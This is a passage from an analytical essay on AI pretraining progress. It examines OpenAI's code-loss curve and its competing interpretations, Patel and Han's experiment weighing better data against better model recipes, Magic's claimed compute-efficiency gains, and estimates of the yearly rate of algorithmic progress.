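Release dates are a slightly imprecise guide to when models were trained. GPT-4.5's training probably ended in September 2024, five months before its release. Going by training dates, OpenAI took about a year and a half to match GPT-4.5, its own best base model, with GPT-5.5.

### Tokenizer, sample size and code

Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, which has about 100,000 tokens, and GPT-4o moved to o200k, which has about twice as many. *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (O'Shei, 2026) points out that a larger vocabulary usually raises the loss per token.

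Suppose o200k split OpenAI's test code into 5% fewer tokens. A model that predicted the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would then have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. That 0.05 difference equals more than two years of progress at METR's slower rate, so without a correction the chart could obscure a gentle improvement after GPT-4. But OpenAI switched to o200k in 2024, so the switch can't explain the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

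OpenAI also admits that it has only a small amount of held-out data. Suppose, for illustration, that the sample has 400 files and the average loss per file has a standard deviation of 0.3. The uncertainty in the overall average is then 0.3 divided by the square root of 400, or 0.015. Much of this uncertainty cancels when comparing two models tested on the same files. A difference of 0.15 between models would be far too large to be noise, but a difference of 0.01 in the flat stretch would mean very little. A small sample may also be unrepresentative, which more careful statistics can't fix.

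Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out. One of Ord's reasons is that newer models train with more focus on code. Suppose a developer raises the share of code in its training text from 10% to 30% and keeps the total number of tokens the same. The model would train on three times as much code, and by the corrected Chinchilla exponent, the part of its loss on code that comes from limited data would shrink by about a third without any extra compute. Its predictions of other text might get slightly worse.

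Not all of the drop in loss is a general improvement in prediction, but a developer whose customers mostly wanted code would still count it as progress. Raschka expects some future gains to come from this kind of "fairly boring" work, such as deciding how much code to include.

Ivanov found that web text and code gave much the same results for open-weight models, which weakens Ord's objection. But those results used mixes of three datasets. Losses on single datasets did not always agree as closely, and OpenAI used a single dataset from one company's codebase. Publishing the same 13 losses on ordinary prose would largely settle whether the objection holds.

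### Two readings of the flat stretch

Raschka thinks the chart confirms that pretraining is not plateauing. Mowshowitz concludes from it that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. These views are compatible because Raschka's covers the whole period and Mowshowitz's covers the middle, though the middle can be interpreted in more than one way.

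OpenAI's pretraining may really have stalled. LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, says it is basically common knowledge that OpenAI spent two years failing to scale it up. At the release of GPT-5.5, Pachocki told reporters that recent AI progress had been "surprisingly slow", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. OpenAI may also have used the same base model for several products. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 have roughly equal losses, as they would if they shared a base. Each reuse adds a point to the chart at the same loss without a new pretraining run.

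OpenAI may instead have got better at pretraining and used the improvement to make models cheaper. A developer that reaches GPT-4's loss with a much smaller model can sell that model to many more people, but the chart would show no progress.

GPT-4o is the best evidence for this reading. If Erdil is right that the model was about an eighth of GPT-4's size, longer training alone can't explain how it reached a similar loss, so OpenAI must also have improved its data or methods.

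Comparing active parameters weakens the argument. GPT-4 reportedly used about 280 billion per token, which isn't much more than GPT-4o's estimated total of 200 billion. More code in GPT-4o's training text could also have helped it match GPT-4 on this test.

There is less evidence for the efficiency reading after GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 cost $8 per million output tokens, only slightly less than GPT-4o's $10. Epoch AI's central estimate of training compute is higher for GPT-5 than for GPT-4o, although some of the difference came from RL. So OpenAI probably turned better pretraining into cheaper models in 2023 and 2024, then relied mostly on post-training until the end of 2025.

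GPT-4.5 used about ten times GPT-4's compute and reached a lower loss, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that pretraining had stopped working. OpenAI then replaced it with the cheaper GPT-4.1, so part of the flat stretch reflects OpenAI's choice of which model to sell.

### What a plot against compute would show

Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, a version OpenAI did not publish. That chart would help a good deal, but it could mislead without figures for model size. The table shows what each explanation predicts for a newer model with the same loss as GPT-4.

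| Explanation | Training compute | Cost of serving |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI reused a base model | same run, so no new point | unchanged |
| Better data or methods, used for a smaller run | lower | usually lower |
| The same data quality and methods, with a smaller model trained for longer | higher | lower |

In the last case, a plot against compute alone would make the newer model look like a step backwards in the developer's methods, because overtraining a model with 400 billion parameters to match one with 1 trillion takes about 1.8 times the compute.

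OpenAI could remove most of the ambiguity by publishing the training compute, active parameters, and number of tokens for each point, and whether the model shares a pretraining run with another. It could also measure the improvement directly by retraining a few small models with its 2023 methods and data and comparing them with new ones at equal compute. However, a multiplier found in small models may not hold for large ones.

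### Anthropic's curve and Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's curve is evidence against a general stall in pretraining. According to a METR update reported by Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

The two companies used different datasets, so the charts can't show which has the better base model. It is safer to compare whether each company's own loss was falling. If Anthropic could keep lowering its loss in 2024 and 2025, the flat stretch in OpenAI's curve was due more to OpenAI's choices or difficulties than to a limit on pretraining.

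Over roughly the same period, the companies' finished models improved at similar rates, 14 ECI points a year at OpenAI and 13 at Anthropic, even though OpenAI's base-model loss barely changed for most of that time. Anthropic also released reasoning models, so its gains didn't come from pretraining alone, but it appears to have relied on pretraining more than OpenAI did.

Anthropic's benchmark scores began rising faster later, in late 2025. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the blogger suggests that the cause may simply be large-scale RL for reasoning, which arrived a year later than at OpenAI. Others credit coding agents that help with AI research. Nostalgebraist points out that nobody explained OpenAI's similar jump in 2024 that way, when such agents weren't good enough to help. The loss curves can't show which explanation is right, because RL doesn't change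 the base model's loss.

That is also Kaplan's main reason for not relying on loss alone. He writes that large-scale RL produced large gains on the ECI and other measures but hardly changed the loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives GPT-4o and o3 capability scores of 127 and 149, presumably on the ECI. This 22-point gap is almost twice the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, but it doesn't appear in the chart of losses. Lorica attributes much of it to RL. Longer answers and better fine-tuning examples probably account for some of the rest.

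Kaplan's other objections are to basing a limit on loss. According to Lorica, he warns that companies held at a given loss would try to get more out of RL and could use the wait to find better ways to train. He evidently thinks both routes can still produce gains. The second also affects how to read the curves, because a company could do years of useful pretraining research before any of it appeared as a lower loss.

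### Why the benchmarks show no matching break

If a better base model makes a more capable product, a sevenfold acceleration in loss should show up in benchmark results. METR found no break at that time in either the ECI or its own METR Capability Index. Epoch AI did find a speed-up, but it came in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was flat.

Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation on 5 December. They think models differ both in how well their base models predict text and in how well they use additional output tokens. A model that uses tokens well can work through a problem in many steps, detect a mistake and try again. Both the ECI and METR's index let models use output tokens flexibly, so either kind of improvement can raise the scores. The balance between the two has varied over time in OpenAI's models.

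On this account, OpenAI gained mostly from better use of tokens in 2024 and 2025, and more from better base models in 2026. The benchmark trend stayed fairly straight because one source of gains took over from the other. METR presents this as a possible explanation in a research note, which gets less review than its reports.

It would also help explain why progress hasn't slowed as RL scaling became more expensive. But it would be something of a coincidence if one source of progress sped up just enough to replace the other.

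Another possible explanation is that the drop in loss comes largely from more code in the training text, and so raises benchmark scores less than its size suggests. The benchmarks might also respond too weakly to improvements at the top of their range. OpenAI could test METR's idea by giving an old base model and a new one the same RL, then comparing them at equal numbers of output tokens. If the new one were no better, the lower loss would matter much less than it appears to.

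### What caused the drop in 2026

More compute, better data and better methods all lower the loss, so the curve can't show how much each contributed. Any of them could lower a model's loss from 0.91 to 0.76.

Estimating how much of the drop in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 came from compute requires an estimate of the unavoidable loss, which even an ideal predictor would have on OpenAI's code. OpenAI hasn't published one, but the unavoidable loss should be below 0.68, since Pachocki expects models to reach 0.68 to 0.70. The table shows how much compute the drop would take with no improvement in data or methods. It uses the corrected Chinchilla exponents, which make the avoidable part of the loss proportional to compute to the power −0.18.

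| Assumed unavoidable loss | Increase in compute needed |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5 times |
| 0.50 | 13 times |
| 0.60 | 41 times |
| 0.65 | about 120 times |

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-6 Astra took about 47 times GPT-4's training compute. If the unavoidable loss is about 0.6, an increase of that size could explain the whole drop in loss to 0.76. If it is 0.65, compute alone is not enough, and better data and methods must supply a further factor of 2.6, or about 5 if half of Astra's compute went into RL. If it is 0.5 or less, the extra compute should have brought the loss well below 0.76. In that case, OpenAI might have spent much of the extra compute on RL or on training a smaller model for longer. These figures are rough because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the exponents to general text, and the model at 0.76 may not be Astra.

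The effect of better data is especially hard to isolate. Loss on a fixed test set is lower when the training text resembles it, so two training datasets of equal general value can give different losses. For this reason, Patel and Han (2026), who varied the training text in an experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, decided that they could not compare their models by loss on one fixed dataset and used benchmark questions instead. OpenAI's chart does compare models by loss on one fixed dataset, presumably across several changes of training data.

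People who follow the companies closely disagree about the likely mix of compute and better data. One METR employee, who posts as Tenobrus and was speaking personally, says that a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from compute efficiency rather than more compute. If so, better data and methods account for much of that acceleration. In its account of Astra, OpenAI credits large investments in pretraining, among other things. Those investments could be in compute, research or both.

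According to gw, the drop happened because OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, applied a two-year backlog of ordinary human research, and then used spare computing capacity for one or more larger runs. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The Decoder reports that he said much the same of GPT-5.5, so Spud was probably that model. By gw's estimate, GPT-6.2 or a related model followed Spud by five or six months. Outsiders usually put the largest training runs at three or four months, so there was enough time for at least one.

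gw calls this the "null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out of its analysis. It explains the timing well, and it doesn't require AI systems to have started speeding up AI research. It fits less well with GPT-4.5, which OpenAI did manage to scale up during the supposed two years of failure. GPT-5.5 also only matched GPT-4.5's loss, which is a modest return on two years of research unless OpenAI used most of it to make the model smaller. The corrected estimate of about 1.5 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 points that way, but its error range is very wide.

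If a backlog caused the drop, the fast rate should not last. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and a model at 0.76 in late 2026, loss fell by about 0.04 a year on average. At that rate, loss would take about 20 months to fall from 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of Pachocki's next range, compared with five to six months at METR's rate for 2026.

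## An experiment comparing better data with better model design

A loss curve cannot separate the effect of better data from that of better methods, but an experiment can if it changes one and keeps the other fixed. Patel and Han did this in September 2026 with public datasets and published training recipes. Others had already suspected the answer. Millidge (2025) argued for it in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really better data.

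### Seven recipes and seven datasets

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose one open model recipe and one public dataset. A recipe covers the architecture, the optimizer, the starting values of the parameters and the learning-rate schedule. The recipes run from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The changes between them include extra normalization steps, which keep the numbers inside the network from growing too large, and a new way of encoding token positions.

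The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, consists of pages from scrapes of the whole web, selected by a classifier that predicts which ones will improve a model.

Seven recipes and seven datasets make 49 combinations. Patel and Han trained models at five compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and looked for the best model size at each. All the models used GPT-2's tokenizer and processed at most 2,048 tokens at a time.

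These are tiny runs. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. One H100 chip working at a third of its top speed would finish in about eight hours, for $17. Training GPT-3 took 31,000 times as much compute.

Comparing the models' loss on one fixed text would have favoured whichever dataset most resembled that text. Testing each model on held-out text from its own dataset doesn't work either, because some text is easier to predict. A model trained on a dataset full of copyright notices and menu bars would have a very low loss on that test but be useless.

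Patel and Han scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DataDecide* page lists all ten, including HellaSwag, BoolQ and MMLU. One sample question is about what people will want to do next after someone pays a bill to keep them from being thrown out.

Patel and Han did use loss to choose the best model size for each combination. This comparison was fair because all the candidates for a combination trained on the same dataset, but the size with the lowest loss may not have the highest benchmark score. *ArchSpace* (2026) found such a mismatch when comparing training settings. Every run ended within 1% of the lowest loss, but the setting with the lowest loss did not have the highest score.

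### Reading the multiplier off two curves

Patel and Han measured compute multipliers in the usual way, but plotted the OLMES score instead of the loss against training compute. Suppose, with invented scores, that models trained on the old dataset score 40.0 at 10¹⁹ FLOP, while models trained on the new dataset score 38.0 at 3.16 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and 40.4 at 10¹⁸. A straight line between the two points for the new dataset, on a logarithmic compute axis, crosses 40.0 at about 8.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The multiplier is 10¹⁹ divided by 8.3 × 10¹⁷, or about 12.

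Small errors in the score change the multiplier a lot. If the old dataset's score had been half a point higher by chance, the multiplier would have been about 9.5. Patel and Han therefore averaged at least three runs, with different random seeds, for every point on these curves.

The table gives their results. The ranges are one standard deviation either way, and the last column compounds the yearly rates.

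| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Multiplier per year | Over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Model recipe | 1.24 (1.19–1.29) | 3.7 |
| Dataset | 1.51 (1.45–1.57) | 12.0 |
| Both | 1.57 (1.49–1.65) | about 15 |

Patel and Han say that data contributed 3.24 times as much as model design, which is data's multiplier of 12.0 divided by model design's 3.7. That somewhat overstates the difference, because multipliers compound. On a logarithmic scale, 12.0 is 1.08 factors of ten and 3.7 is 0.57, so data contributed 1.9 times as much.

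Both gains look small next to the growth in compute. At the long-run rate of 4.3-fold a year, training compute grows about 6,300-fold in six years, while the two improvements together yield a 15-fold gain, or 1.57-fold a year. But that rate is far below the usual estimates of overall algorithmic progress, around threefold a year, and Patel and Han give several reasons why their method would miss part of that progress.

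### Whether the two gains are independent

Patel and Han conclude that the gains from data and model design are mostly independent, meaning that a better recipe helps about equally on any dataset. To test this, they took the scores of all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and fitted a simple sum:

score = average + effect of the recipe + effect of the dataset

The sum explains 88% of the variance in the scores. The remaining 12% comes from noise and from any recipes and datasets that work unusually well or badly together.

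The compute multipliers, by contrast, suggest that the gains are not independent. If they were, changing both the recipe and the dataset should give a multiplier of 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44. The measured multiplier is about 15, about a third of that.

Starting from the 2019 recipe and dataset, switching to the 2025 dataset first gives a multiplier of 12.0, and the 2025 recipe then multiplies that by only 1.25. Switching to the 2025 recipe first gives 3.7, and the dataset then multiplies that by about 4. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for most of the joint gain in either order, but its share falls from 92% if it comes first to 52% if it comes second.

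The sum can fit well even though the multipliers disagree by a factor of three, mostly because explaining 88% of the variance in scores is weak evidence that the two gains don't overlap. Suppose recipes and datasets each improve in six equal steps, scores rise with the logarithm of compute, and the overlap between the two gains grows in proportion to both. An overlap large enough to cut the joint multiplier from 44 to 15 would then account for only about 3% of the variance, and the sum would explain the other 97%. The effects for each recipe and dataset are averages over the whole grid, so they absorb most of the overlap. The sum is wrong mainly at the corners of the grid, and the joint multiplier compares two of those corners.

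So the fit is compatible with a large overlap or with none, since Patel and Han trained only one model for each cell of the grid and can't separate overlap from luck. *DataDecide* (2025), which compared 25 datasets, repeated even its largest runs with three random seeds for this reason.

Noise probably explains some of the gap. The range for the joint gain compounds to between 11 and 20, while the low ends of the ranges for the two separate gains multiply to 26. If the three errors were independent, the gap would be about 2.4 standard deviations. They aren't fully independent, because all three comparisons share a starting point, but noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

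Scale could also explain part of the gap. The 2025 recipe alone matches the old score with 2.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the 2025 recipe and dataset together match it with 6.7 × 10¹⁷, a quarter as much. If newer recipes help less in smaller models, the joint multiplier will be lower than the product of the separate multipliers, even when the two gains add up perfectly at every budget. But to explain the whole gap, the recipe's benefit would have to shrink by about four fifths over that fourfold drop in compute, which seems too abrupt.

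The main cause is most likely a real overlap between the gains from better data and those from better model design. A very small model answering easy questions may have limited room to improve, and cleaner text and a better optimizer could both help it learn the same common facts sooner.

In larger models, better data may instead increase the benefit of better architectures. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) compares architectures with 1.3 billion to 8 billion parameters and finds that stronger data lets models learn more skills for the same compute, which makes differences between architectures easier to see. If so, the joint gain should exceed the product of the separate gains, but nobody has measured every combination of data and architecture at that size.

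### Advances that only matter in large runs

Patel and Han warn against concluding that six years of work on model design achieved little. They think its main contribution was making larger runs possible. As models and clusters grow, training becomes unstable, memory runs out and chips sit idle while others finish. Much of model research removes these obstacles. An advance that lets a company use 100,000 chips instead of 1,000 may show no gain (a compute multiplier of 1) in a run that fits on one chip.

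Their recipes contain examples. OLMo-2's extra normalization and the parallel layers of GPT-NeoX, an earlier open model, may help mainly at larger scale. A change in Llama 3 that shrinks the KV cache makes a model cheaper to serve, which a count of training FLOP doesn't capture. FlashAttention speeds up training by moving less data in and out of memory, but it doesn't change the FLOP count. Patel and Han's list of improvements between GPT-2 and OLMo-2 omits mixture of experts, which *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates made training two to three times as efficient.

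*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the problem with made-up numbers. A mixture of experts might have a multiplier of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP. A researcher who tested it only in small runs would probably discard it.

The 3.7 figure could also be too high for small models. *Physics of Language Models* notes that with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, differences between architectures can nearly disappear once researchers tune every model carefully. Such a run uses 78 times the compute of Patel and Han's largest. Patel and Han seriously tuned only one setting, the peak learning rate. For OLMo-2 they used values that Ai2 had published for small models, but for the other six recipes they fitted a formula to a few test runs. Some of OLMo-2's advantage may therefore come from better settings. They expect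 the true uncertainty on the model side to be larger than their error bars.

### One kind of test, mostly one source of text

The results for the Pile show how much the choice of benchmark matters. The Pile combines 22 sources, including medical papers, computer code, court opinions, patents and parliamentary debates, but models trained on it scored much lower on OLMES than models trained on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han didn't find this surprising, since code and patents do little to prepare a model for multiple-choice questions in everyday English. A programming test might well have reversed the order, so the 12.0 figure applies only to the kind of question in OLMES.

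OLMES may also be relatively insensitive to differences in data. *Comparison of eval metrics for OLMoE data ablations* compared 1-billion-parameter models trained on an older and a newer mix of text. Scores on the OLMES tasks changed much less between the two mixes than scores on another common set of benchmarks. This makes the signal smaller relative to the noise, but it doesn't necessarily make the multiplier too low, because OLMES scores may respond just as weakly to more compute.

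Noise may have affected the results for GPT-NeoX's recipe. It beat GPT-2's recipe at every budget up to 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP but did worse at 10¹⁹ FLOP, even though its loss on a set of educational web pages was lower. The multipliers for GPT-NeoX and the Pile are also less reliable than the rest because Patel and Han had to extend the curves beyond the runs they had trained.

Most of the seven datasets are different selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The experiment therefore measures how much better people became at choosing from roughly the same text. It leaves out text that experts write for AI companies, newly acquired sources and synthetic data, so it may understate how much data has helped the leading companies. Selection is also limited by the number of good pages on the web. If synthetic data turned out to be a poor substitute for new text, Patel and Han would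 expect the main source of pretraining progress to stall, though they say they have no particular reason to think so.

### Why filtering may matter less in large models

A small model has little capacity, so what it learns from useless pages takes the place of something better. Patel and Han suggest that today's large models, unlike the small models of 2019, have capacity to spare and can learn from mediocre text without losing much.

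Their second reason is easier to check with arithmetic. Suppose a developer has 30 trillion tokens of web text and wants to train on 33 trillion, as DeepSeek did with V4 Pro. Without a filter, the model trains on each page about once. With a filter that keeps only a tenth of the text, it trains on each remaining page 11 times. Patel and Han say that dozens of passes over a small, excellent dataset work worse than fewer passes over a larger, more ordinary one. Overtraining makes the shortage worse because it uses more tokens.

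Strict filtering had no downside in this experiment because a run on 5.8 billion tokens doesn't exhaust even OpenWebText. The 12.0 figure therefore includes the benefit of choosing good pages but not the penalty for running out of them.

Larger training runs would also put the old datasets at a disadvantage, however. A developer using OpenWebText would have to repeat it 33 times to train on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens. The newer datasets are much larger as well as cleaner, but their size gives them no advantage in runs this small. Patel and Han expect even the Pile to overtake OpenWebText at larger scale because there is more of it. So as models grow, strict selection probably becomes less valuable and a large supply of data more valuable, but we can't tell from the experiment which effect is stronger. The claim about spare capacity is also a conjecture that Patel and Han didn't test.

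### Replies and other evidence

No replication seems to have been published so far. One reader of the article objected to the use of benchmarks and proposed generative perplexity instead, which measures how well a separate model predicts the text that the tested model writes. This would avoid the peculiarities of multiple-choice questions, but it would give good scores to bland, repetitive writing, which is easy to predict, and to text that resembles the separate model's training data.

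In an independent guess from February 2026, better data also contributes more than better learning algorithms, though by a narrower margin. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* considers nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it cost $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. The essay splits this 600-fold saving into 8-fold from better data, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, and the rest from cheaper hardware and more efficient use of it, but presents this only as a split that would fit the total.

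The balance may also have shifted since. In August 2025, Millidge thought better algorithms were beginning to contribute more than they had from 2022 to 2024, and pointed to DeepSeek's memory-saving form of attention and the new optimizer Muon, neither of which OLMo-2 uses.

A larger version of the experiment would do more to settle the question than further argument would. Running each of the 49 combinations three times at 10²¹ FLOP per run, a hundred times the largest budget so far, would cost about $250,000 in chip time at the same prices, not counting any tuning.

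Patel and Han report that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt drew a different conclusion from the results. He argues that many past improvements in data look like something automated researchers could find by trial and error, training on different versions of a dataset and keeping what works. At $17 a run, an AI agent could try 300 filters for about $5,000. Testing whether a successful filter still helps at 100 times the compute would cost $1,700 a run.

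## Magic's 2026 training recipe and the pace of algorithmic progress

Patel and Han compared public recipes in runs small enough for a single chip. In the same month, Magic, a small company that builds models for coding and AI research, reported a much larger gain from a private recipe in much larger runs. According to its paper *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), Magic matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times less compute. The run used 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, half as much as GPT-3's, and cost about $0.5 million on Nvidia's GB200 chips. A run ten times larger, which cost about $4 million, beat every open-weight base model in the comparison on the main tests. Magic reported these figures itself and has a commercial interest in them because it has a model to sell.

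Magic describes the gain as the product of tens of changes to architecture, optimizer, training objective and data. Each change can be small, since thirty improvements of 14% each would compound to a gain of about 50-fold.

### Bits per byte and the fitted curve

Magic compared models by bits per byte, a form of pretraining loss that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. It is the model's total surprise over a text, divided by 0.693 to convert it to bits and then by the number of bytes in the text. In ordinary English text, each character is one byte. In "I really like chocolate", the three predicted words have a total surprise of 9.21 and take up 22 characters, including their spaces, so the invented model scores 0.60 bits per byte. Merging "really like" into one token changes the loss per token but not the total, so the score stays at 0.60.

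The code in the test came from Magic's own codebase and from private codebases it acquired from other start-ups. The papers were recent and had few citations. For mathematics, Kimi K3 wrote step-by-step solutions to private problems, and Magic kept the ones with correct answers. Magic also dropped test documents that shared a 96-character passage with its training data. It couldn't do this for the training data of other companies' models, so any overlap there would have helped those models.

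Magic used its current recipe to train four models, with compute ranging from about 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP, and fitted a scaling law to the results. On code, they scored 0.246, 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194. V4 Pro scored 0.202 after 9.67 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The fitted curve reaches that score at about 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 48 times less compute.

Given the slopes of this curve, an error of 0.001 in V4 Pro's score would change the multiplier by 14% to 34%. Such errors are plausible because Magic found faults in some of the standard software for running open models. Magic had another company, Fireworks, check the baseline figures.

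### How much the multiplier depends on the test

The table shows how many times less compute Magic's recipe needs to match each open model.

| Held-out text | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K2 | Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 48 | 31 | 47 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 127 | 58 | 15 |
| Research papers, all subjects | 45 | 41 | 35 |
| Computer science papers | 120 | 108 | 69 |
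| Engineering papers | 48 | 49 | 38 |
| Physics papers | 29 | 29 | 24 |
| Mathematics papers | 21 | 16 | 22 |

Against V4 Pro, the multiplier is 127 on worked solutions to maths problems and 21 on mathematics papers, a sixfold difference within one subject. A language model wrote the worked solutions, so a model trained on many similar solutions will predict them well. That might also be why Nemotron does so much better than V4 Pro on the worked solutions, despite using only two thirds as much compute.

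Magic chose its training text to favour code and computer science, the subjects that matter most to it. It also built narrower tests of knowledge in 167 domains, including some it had deprioritized, such as local news, sports and facts about notable people. It had another company's model rewrite the documents first, so that the tests wouldn't reward memorizing exact wording. For each domain, Magic plots a separate multiplier comparing its model with the best open model in that domain, on a scale from 100 times in Magic's favour to 100 times in the open model's. The headline factor of 50 doesn't include these domains, so it doesn't measure a gain in general knowledge.

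A low loss also doesn't guarantee a good product. Nemotron roughly matches or beats V4 Pro on most of the tests in the table, but Magic notes that it does poorly on benchmarks after RL and suspects its post-training was weaker. Magic's larger model responded well to RL, scoring above 90% on the 2026 AIME after RL that used about 0.2% as much compute as its pretraining. That is decent evidence that the base model is good at mathematics, but it doesn't show that the model would match V4 Pro after full post-training.

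### Costs outside the comparison

DeepSeek overtrained V4 Pro. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a compute-optimal dense model would reach the same loss with about a third of the compute. If Magic's runs were close to compute-optimal, overtraining would explain a factor of about 3, leaving a factor of about 16 for better methods and data. This estimate is rough because the formula fits mixture-of-experts models only loosely, and Magic reports its runs' total FLOP but not their parameter or token counts.

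A developer can also lower the loss by adding more experts, which the 6ND rule doesn't count. The extra memory needed to serve the model could therefore offset some of Magic's saving in training.

The $0.5 million figure is the cost of repeating Magic's result once the recipe exists, and it excludes the runs it took to find the recipe. The footnotes in Magic's post list three earlier generations of models, which together took 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times as much as the largest run with the current recipe and two thirds as much as V4 Pro's final run. At the price per FLOP of Magic's recent $4 million run, they would have cost about $16 million. DeepSeek had development runs too, so this doesn't cancel Magic's advantage.

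The largest gap in the comparison is that it leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which don't release their base models. Magic may be 50 times more efficient than DeepSeek but no more efficient than OpenAI.

### Kimi K3 and Muse Spark

Other developers reported smaller gains in 2026. Kimi puts K3's scaling efficiency at about 2.5 times that of K2, which came out a year earlier. It credits a sparser mixture of experts, refined training and data recipes, and two changes to how information moves through the network. One of these changes, Attention Residuals, lets a layer draw selectively on earlier layers instead of receiving an equally weighted sum of them all.

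Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes a nine-month rebuild of its pretraining, covering architecture, optimization and data. Meta fitted a scaling law to a series of small models and found that the new recipe could match the capabilities of its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. Magic estimates Muse Spark's gain in compute efficiency over Kimi K2 at only 3.3 times, so roughly a factor of 3 of Meta's improvement came from catching up with a model that already existed.

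If we divide Magic's multipliers over K2 on its three main tests by these figures, Magic's recipe would be 12 to 23 times as efficient as K3's and 9 to 18 times as efficient as Muse Spark's. I wouldn't rely on those numbers, because each company used its own tests, and results can differ sixfold within mathematics alone.

### Estimates of a yearly rate

The usual figure for algorithmic progress, about threefold a year, goes back to 2024. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 and added time to the Chinchilla formula:

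L = E + A/(N × e^(g₁t))^α + B/(D × e^(g₂t))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g₁ and g₂ are the rates at which better methods make each parameter and each token more effective. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the two gains multiply. If each parameter became 1.5 times as effective every year and each token 1.9 times as effective, the compute needed to reach a given loss would fall 2.85-fold a year.

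Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, a 2.8-fold reduction a year. Their 90% interval for the halving time ran from 2 to 22 months, or from a 64-fold to a 1.5-fold reduction a year. Over nine years, the central estimate compounds to a 22,000-fold gain, but no two models in their data showed a gain that large.

Anson Ho has since criticized the work himself in an essay for Epoch AI. The formula assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given date, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, argued that correcting for this could make the estimated rate of progress as much as nine times slower. Magic's result illustrates the problem. V4 Pro was five months old when Magic published, but a 48-fold gap would take three and a half years to open if methods improved threefold a year. Differences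 between developers can be larger than a year or two of progress across the field.

Estimates for more recent models are higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability fell between 2023 and 2025. For each level, it fits a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any before them. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and 60-fold on a weighted average. Both figures include gains from post-training. For the following year, it forecasts a fall of about 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

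Estimates of algorithmic progress based on so few models can be far too high. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI points out that a fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or about 240 million-fold, in a year. Distillation also inflates the estimates, because the small model's training compute doesn't include the compute used to train the large model it learned from.

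Ho's best guess in February 2026 was that algorithmic progress, counting post-training, was about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. He cautioned that his guess could easily change. Patel and Han's figure of 1.57-fold a year is below that interval, but it covers only pretraining, using public methods and very small runs.

### Methods that pay off at large scale

The size of the runs may explain much of the disagreement. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reconstruct the 22,000-fold gain from individual improvements. They removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Combined with the switch to transformers, the improvements made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an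 LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. This was less than the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate gains, a shortfall similar to the one in Patel and Han's results.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes, and the transformer's advantage grew as the models improved. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

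A method is scale-dependent if its compute multiplier changes with the size of the run. Suppose an old and a new method do equally well at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Halving the avoidable loss from there takes 100 times the compute with the old method and 50 times with the new one.

| Avoidable loss | Old method (FLOP) | New method (FLOP) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁸ | 1 |
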